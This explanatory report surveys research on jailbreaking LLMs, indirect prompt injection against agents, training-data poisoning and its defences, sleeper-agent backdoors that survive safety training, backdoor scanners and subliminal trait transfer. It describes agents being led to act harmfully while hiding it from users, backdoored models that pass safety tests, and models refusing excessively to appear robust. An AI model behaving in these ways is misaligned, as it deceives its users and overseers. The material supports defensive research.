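For the two weaker models, FAR.AI calculated the cost per universal jailbreak by dividing its spending on random search by the number it found. It found 63 on Grok 4.5 at $58 each, so it spent about $3,700 on that model. By the same calculation, it spent about $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This method can't give a cost when the number found is zero, so for the two stronger models FAR.AI estimated a lower limit. If a share *p* of all possible attacks were universal, the chance that *n* random attacks would all fail is

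(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 333 attacks is universal. FAR.AI combined this limit with the price of each query to estimate a cost of about $14,200. It assumed that the attacker saves money by trying every attack on a few requests and thoroughly testing only the promising ones. The estimate applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool, and an attacker with a better technique might pay much less.

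In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, but this compares figures from two different methods. The report's appendix applies the second method to all four models. Leaving out biology, it puts the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lower limit on the cost of breaking the stronger models is 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini. The gap is still large, and the ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

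The costs for individual fields vary more between the two methods. The announcement lists cyber as Grok's weakest field, at $24, but under the second method it is the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok broke. The second method counts a near-identical jailbreak as less than a full discovery and includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every field, although the full report found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

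In its announcement, FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and gives several caveats. The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than as real prices. The team tested models only in chat, not as agents that carry out tasks, and left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which cost more but can work better against well-defended models.

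### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which sets out common jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them. The standard requires that no known or easily found combination can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

The standard is deliberately low. It covers only attacks that take few resources and little effort to find, and Timm and colleagues argue that other developers already defend against them. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that its developer could have added. Passing is weaker evidence that a model is protected, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm. FAR.AI proposes that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, and plans to revise it as attacks and defences change.

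### Known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models

FAR.AI tested only closed models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight ones for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They chose 24 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, from violent crime to defamation. Each model received the requests first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the difference that the jailbreaks make:

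gap = unsafe responses under attack − unsafe responses to plain requests.

Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The biggest increases were in categories where models had rarely given unsafe responses to plain requests, such as violent crime, where the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. A model might give fewer because it recognises a jailbreak and refuses, or because it fails to understand a disguised request. The judge may also have misread unusual responses. Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and eight models are too few to show that size was the cause.

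These results partly measure transfer. The researchers had tuned the attacks on three models, keeping whichever settings worked best. Only one of those, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight models in the benchmark, so its gap may be too high. The other seven faced attacks tuned on other models, in some cases an older model from the same developer.

### Attacks on agents, rerun from model to model

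The most direct evidence on transfer comes from contests in which people attack AI agents. An agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to read email, run code or make purchases. This exposes it to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

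The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. More than half worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, but only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus figure includes attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus, at least half of which worked again. Without them, its rate would be at most about 1.7%.

Transfer also depended heavily on where an attack had first succeeded.

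| Model the attacks had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% on a second try | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that break a well-defended model thus tend to work on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on stronger models exploit more basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. The pattern may also be a selection effect, since an attack that has broken the hardest target has passed a more demanding test. Either way, the most urgent attacks for a defender to test are those that have broken a stronger model.

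Some attacks were both universal and transferable. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

These transfer rates are probably higher than an outside attacker would achieve. The set contained only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model before trying it on the next. They also saw the agent's earlier conversation, which a real attacker usually would not. The percentages in the top row are rough because only 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were available to rerun.

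*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a 2025 paper from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, covers an earlier and larger contest with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, more than 60,000 of them successful. It reports that attacks on the more robust models again transferred best. Attacks also transferred well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fits the evidence that similar models share weaknesses. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, if at all.

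### How long a model takes to break

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has also measured how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. His team had still found a jailbreak for every model it had tried to test.

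One model took about five hours to break for requests about biological misuse, but around ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across developers, recent models took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies credits the improvement mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards, and to a lesser extent to greater capability. He reports much less progress when attackers can alter a model's weights.

He describes time as a rough measure, and it depends on who is attacking. But these results are a useful check on FAR.AI's zeros, because the institute's experts look for new attacks and adapt them to the target. They could still break a model in a day even if it resists every attack on a fixed list.

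### Earlier results

People came to expect attacks to transfer easily largely because of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues reported in 2023, but a 2024 study found that such triggers transferred inconsistently. In 2026, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the success rates in some of the original papers. Among the reasons they give are that attacks tuned to one family of models do not always work on others, and that newer models may resist attacks that worked a few years ago.

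### Why the rates are hard to compare

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require the answer to provide the harmful help requested. Timm and colleagues used the stricter kind of test, counting an attack as successful only if an automated judge rated the answer compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. Compared with human labels, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% bar, so FAR.AI has probably undercounted universal jailbreaks.

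The MLCommons judge was more likely to flag a safe response as unsafe than to pass an unsafe one. On a set of responses labelled by people, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. It must have been more accurate on the benchmark's own responses, because at those error rates it would have flagged 37.9% of them even if all were safe, and the benchmark's overall unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65%. Nobody knows how much more accurate it was, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

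The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent contest, this gives 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some scenarios are harder than others. Still, the contest results differ greatly depending on the measure. Participants broke Opus in only 0.5% of attempts, but in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The 2025 contest paper reports that one query per scenario broke models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and that ten queries brought most models close to 100%.

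A model may also comply with a harmful request but give a useless answer. Earlier researchers found that jailbreaks sometimes make a model's answers worse, an effect they called the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they obtained were accurate. They argue that this should not change their ranking of the models, and cite 2026 research in which the effect disappeared as models became more capable. If that finding holds, defenders cannot rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers less useful to attackers.

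Static tests run the same fixed list of attacks on every model and are easy to repeat. But they go out of date as developers fix known weaknesses, and a model can do well on the list and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Contests include attackers who adapt, but participants choose which models to focus on and share what they learn, so no two models face quite the same test. Gray Swan has tried to keep its results current by repeating the agent contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new version that October with $300,000 in prizes.

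Comparisons between open and closed models are also difficult because the safeguards around a model may matter as much as the model itself. In *Toward a safer future*, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) says it tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers because an attacker could do the same. This realistically reflects what an attacker would face, but a company that adds its own filters to an open-weight model may get better protection than the score suggests.

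A model can also easily resist attacks by refusing too many requests. Artificial Analysis therefore gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. FAR.AI's tests used only harmful requests, so its leaderboard doesn't show how often the two strongest models refuse legitimate requests.

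## What protects a model while its training data are collected?

Developers train large models mostly on web pages that other people wrote and can change. The collections are too big for anyone to read, so developers depend on records, automatic checks and filters to keep out planted material. Developers can also filter out dangerous knowledge, so a later jailbreak would expose less of it.

### How one source reaches many models

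Few developers collect all their data themselves. Many start from public datasets, whose makers often reuse one another's data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, give the example of English Wikipedia, which supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. A false statement on one page can therefore end up in models from unrelated companies.

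Carlini and colleagues also studied ten image datasets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of storing them, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the pictures, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then, an address may have a new owner who has put something else there. The researchers estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large datasets for $60. They took over a few lapsed addresses themselves, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

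Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit even if volunteers remove it minutes later. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they thought Wikipedia's limits on editing would prevent an attack of that size. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

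### How many poisoned documents it takes

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data to poison a model. Researchers used to measure poison this way. If the required share is 0.1%, larger datasets are safer, because 0.1% of a huge collection is more than most attackers could write.

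The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the ordinary text that taught the model a harmless backdoor, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Including repeat runs and some variations in the amount of ordinary text, they trained 72 models.

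Souly and colleagues measured the effect of the poisoned documents by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned documents.

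The 250 planted documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If every document in the largest training set had been as long as the planted ones, the set would have contained about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have had a 1.6% chance of finding at least one of the 250.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor was more serious. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, even when the harmless examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the backdoor. Experiments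 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

The figure of 250 documents may not apply to other attacks or larger models. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the study does not show how many documents it would take to make a model write insecure code or an agent misuse its tools. The largest model tested was also small by current standards.

The main experiment also left out post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through. When Souly and colleagues added post-training in a smaller experiment, their pretraining backdoors did not survive. They describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived post-training, but those that made it give harmful answers mostly did not. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues reported backdoors that did survive, especially in larger models, but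 they had not planted them during pretraining.

The finding about numbers still changes what a defender should do, because a safeguard that tolerates a fixed percentage of bad data allows more bad examples, and so gets weaker, as the dataset grows.

### Recording where the data came from

A developer can record every document's address, collection date and any later processing, as government guidance on data security advises. If someone later discovers a bad source, the developer can use these records to find everything that came from it and work out which models were trained on it, although the records don't prevent poisoned data from getting in.

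Carlini and colleagues also propose publishing the records in a shared log. Anyone could then check whether a maintainer had given every user the same data, and could report incorrect captions or lapsed addresses. They base the idea on the public log of certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

A record of where a document came from does not show whether its content is safe. If someone makes a malicious edit to a respected encyclopedia, the record will still list the encyclopedia as the source. Records take little storage compared with the data, but keeping the original files as evidence can be expensive or illegal. The pictures listed in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image links, would fill several hundred terabytes, and the dataset's maintainers do not own the copyright to them.

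### Checking that files have not changed

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel of a picture gives a completely different code. If a dataset's maintainer publishes the hash of each picture when first collecting it, users can recompute the hash after downloading and throw away any picture whose hash doesn't match.

Carlini and colleagues proposed hashes as the main fix for the image datasets, and many maintainers adopted them. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they recorded. Sharing data can spread weaknesses, but it can also spread fixes, because each of these changes protects everyone who later uses the dataset or program.

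However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

A hash detects any change made after the maintainer computed it, but not content that was already bad, so the maintainer has to compute it promptly. Collecting COYO-700M, a set of 747 million images, took nearly a year, and on the day of its release 0.1% of the images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

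Rejecting every picture whose hash has changed can discard a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million pictures with what they could download in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, many of which had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Some hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a harmful picture to match the original's hash.

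Wikipedia's pages are supposed to change, so its defense has to rely on the timing of snapshots. The researchers suggested taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The delay would help less for rarely visited articles and for languages with few editors, and editors would still miss changes that look correct to a human reader. Wikipedia's staff acknowledged the weakness after the researchers notified them, but the researchers did not report that Wikipedia had adopted either proposal.

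### Removing duplicates and outliers

Developers remove repeated documents mainly because repetition wastes computing power, but removing them also stops an attacker from multiplying the effect of one document by copying it to many sites. It does little against an attacker who varies the text. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted differed from one another, so a search for exact duplicates would have missed them. Removing near-duplicates too catches more, but it also deletes similar legitimate text, such as different editions of a law.

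Repetition can also be evidence that data are trustworthy. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate websites, since an attacker would then have to tamper with all of them. A developer using this test has to count the copies before removing duplicates.

Outlier removal deletes text that is very unlike the rest of the training data. It might well have stopped the attack in the 2025 study, because the planted text was gibberish. Real attacks could use fluent text, which is another reason not to treat the study as a forecast of them. The drawback of outlier removal is false alarms. Souly and colleagues point out that real data are full of oddities, and a filter that deletes whatever looks strange will also delete computer code, dialect and poetry.

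### Filtering by content

A content filter judges what a document is about or what a model might learn from it. It can remove pages that openly show the behaviour an attacker wants, such as a dangerous question followed by a helpful answer. This filtering can take little computing power. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a dataset of more than 500 billion tokens with less than 1% of the computing power they used to train a model on it.

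Filtering is less reliable against poison that looks harmless. Bouaziz and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can learn a planted response even if the training data never contain the prompt that triggers it, so a filter has nothing obvious to detect. Text written by another AI model can also pass on that model's traits without any visible sign. Carlini and colleagues also cite a warning by Birhane and others that careless filtering tends to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

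A filter does make an attack harder, by an amount that is easy to estimate. If it removes a share *q* of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs *N* of them in the training set has to plant

*N* / (1 − *q*).

With *N* at 250, a filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must place to 2,500. That may be enough to expose an attacker who can place only a few hundred. But the formula assumes the filter removes the same share whatever the attacker writes. An attacker who learns what the filter misses can write every document to get past it, which brings *q* close to zero.

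### Limiting any one source's share

A developer can cap how much text comes from any one website, which limits what someone who controls a single site can contribute. But the result from Souly and colleagues shows that a cap set at a small percentage of the dataset can still let in enough documents to poison a model. If a developer allowed each site 0.1% of the largest dataset in their study, one site could contribute 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. That is more than 600 times the number their attack needed.

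The cap would help against this kind of attack only if it limited each site to a small number of documents, perhaps 100. Applying that limit to every site would discard nearly all of Wikipedia and most newspapers' archives. A more practical rule would set low caps for unknown sites and higher ones for sites with editors, although this would shift the risk to the trusted sites. For sites that anyone can edit, it would make more sense to cap the number of documents per contributor than per site.

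An attacker can get around a cap by spreading documents over many sites, so the developer also needs to know which sites share an owner. Neither Souly's team nor Carlini's tested a cap. A cap's effect on model quality would depend on how much good text it excluded.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

All the defences described so far try to keep an attacker's material out of the training data. Developers can use the same tools to remove genuine material that they don't want a model to learn. A jailbreak can override a model's refusal, but it can't extract information the model doesn't have. This is true wherever the jailbreak came from, so developers who leave out the knowledge don't have to predict which attacks will transfer.

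O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the idea on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They filtered the data in two steps. They first searched for documents with at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which another language model had drawn up from papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two and were kept without further checks. They then used a small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, to judge whether the rest were about the unwanted topics. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

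The team built a stricter version by skipping the classifier and deleting every document that the word search flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents for the main part of pretraining and 9.36% of those for a final phase that used higher-quality text. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase were therefore classified as harmless, which suggests that a word list alone can remove a lot of ordinary science.

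They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted biology, but the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

The more important test was whether someone could put the knowledge back. Earlier researchers had reversed other safeguards with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One likely reason is that fine-tuning usually hides a model's abilities without removing them, as Jain and colleagues found in 2023, so a safeguard added that way is easier to undo than one that prevents the model from learning the subject.

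Filtering did not help when the missing information was in the prompt or the model could look it up with a search tool, because the filtered models could still use it. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, gave partial protection in these cases. No combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information.

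The experiments also leave some doubt about how well the method would work on a leading model. The questions tested harmless knowledge related to weapons, since the researchers had good reason not to test dangerous knowledge. The models were also fairly weak, because the team stopped training once a model could answer half of the questions, compared with a quarter by guessing. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains in its training data.

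### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights and about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a report for The Next Web, says the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) adds that it also removed such material from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming.

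Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with its own test, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in real software. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, or about a sixth.

The effect was much smaller than in the biology experiments, partly because the filtering started late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as K3 with further training. Moonshot filtered the data only in the later stages, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining. Moonshot also found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had grown steadily as training continued, partly because security material was mixed in with general data. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill,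 which the company wanted to keep, and a filter can remove specialist facts more cleanly than a skill that overlaps with a useful one.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep freely available weights from raising the overall limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it ranked K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models. The filtered version also scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that got 85.7%, though the unfiltered version would have scored above it.

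The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on simulated computer networks. It reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new networks, and that neither model completed the hardest one. No open-weight model had reached that level before. So the filtering is compatible with Moonshot's aim of staying behind the closed models, but it still left the public with a very capable hacking tool.

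### Why open-weight models depend most on this stage

Developers can use later filters and corrections to make up for poor data in a hosted model, but not in downloaded copies of an open-weight one. People who download a model can remove even the refusals that its developer trained into the weights. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (University of Waterloo, August 2026) reports that researchers at the university and FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

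Missing knowledge is harder to get around than a safeguard that can be switched off, because an attacker has to find the information and then either train the model on it or supply it with each request. This is a real obstacle when the information is scarce or takes expertise to recognise, but a small one when a web search will find it.

The developer also has to find any backdoor or dangerous ability before release, and the time for this may be shrinking. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

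Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention, and the people who do this work need to understand attacks. The developer of a closed model can leave that knowledge in and offer it only to vetted customers. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same abilities, so its developer has to make one choice about filtering for all of them.

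## What weaknesses come with reused models and copied outputs?

Most organisations download a pretrained language model and fine-tune it for their own task rather than train one from scratch. Some merge several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, and others distil a large model into a smaller one. Many developers publish the resulting models for others to build on, so the model in a product may be several steps removed from its original base.

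IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a programme on backdoors in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls the supply chain of outside data and models a major vulnerability, because no single organisation can realistically vet everything it uses from that chain.

### Weak points that pass from parent to child

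The first evidence that models inherit vulnerabilities came from image models. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reported that adversarial examples transferred better between networks linked by fine-tuning than between networks trained independently. It warned that an attacker could release a pretrained model to attack whatever people built from it. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found similar inheritance in systems that caption pictures or answer questions about them. Attacks prepared on a public model degraded the systems built from it on every task tested.

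*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) studied chains of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On average, 78.57% of the weak points found in an upstream model carried over to the model fine-tuned from it, and the rate was above 60% for four of the six attack methods. Fine-tuning therefore did little to repair the flaws. Unrelated classifiers also share weaknesses, so inheritance may not explain all of the overlap.

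### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Those weak points arose by accident during training, but backdoors can also be planted deliberately. In their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to repeat a hostile sentence when a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The models otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then put them through standard safety training to see what would happen to the backdoors.

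The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

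Further training weakens or removes some backdoors. The simple ones that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining disappeared in post-training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while backdoors designed to last kept more than 99%. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, even though the model learned that task almost as well as a clean model did (91.55% accuracy versus 91.68%).

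A firm can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model, and good results on its own task are no evidence that the model is clean. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem, so a firm that finds one will often do better to replace the model than to repair it.

### How well scanners find backdoors

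The IARPA programme tested two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with, but these oddities become too faint to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

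Language models make that search enormous. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible triggers that are five tokens long. In February 2026, a team at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the very examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

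1. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. It picks out strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the strings by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from its usual answer.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

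The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

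Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a low false positive rate can make most warnings false when few models have backdoors. In a library of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, the scanner would catch about nine of the ten, but with a 1% false positive rate it would also flag about 100 clean models. A person can check each warning, though, because the scanner also returns the suspected trigger.

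The final step also assumes some idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and a different kind of backdoor would need its own. Microsoft's accompanying announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, requires access to the model's files and should be one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-misses of its trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

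*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step on a harder case, a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed string. Only one of 512 samples from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. The paper did not test the full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't find a trigger if the first step turns up no trace of it.

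The broadest comparison is *ToxScreen*, for which Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

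A simpler method ranked about 24,000 candidate strings by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour on about 150 prompts. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, whereas a defender would have to guess it. Testing every token in a 24,000-token vocabulary on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and there are 576 million possible pairs of tokens. A list of strings is also little help when the trigger is a topic or a style.

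Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could justify a closer look even if nobody finds the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that it is a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

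Deciding what counts as a backdoor is also difficult. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans without any attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a scanner that detects one has found a real flaw, but the detection is not evidence that anyone sabotaged the model.

### Traits that pass through a model's outputs

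In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait to another model through text that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. A developer who uses only another model's outputs avoids its weights and can read and filter the text before training on it, but this may not be enough to keep such traits out.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure. They gave one model, the teacher, standing instructions that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instructions about cats, but it often named the cat when asked for its favourite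 animal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on numbers might have this effect whatever the teacher's preference. Training on numbers from a teacher with neutral instructions barely moved the student's internal activity towards the preference, while numbers from the animal-loving teacher moved it steadily that way. In another test, the researchers kept the instructions about the animal but removed the corresponding direction from the teacher's internal activity while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the effect.

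Filtering didn't stop the transfer because there was no word or idea to remove. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and no reader would connect those numbers with cats. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a language model removes any answer that hints at the preference. The preference still gets through, but later researchers found faint traces in the text that people and models could often spot, so a better filter might help against phantom transfer.

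### Why the base model matters

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training on numbers can transfer a preference. Suppose both weights start at 0. The model's output on the number task is *a* + *b*, and *b* alone determines how strongly it favours cats. The teacher is a copy with *b* raised to 1, so its output on the number task is 1. A student that also starts at (0, 0) and learns to output 1 will raise both weights to 0.5, because both affect the output equally. The student then favours cats half as strongly as the teacher does, without having been trained on any questions about cats.

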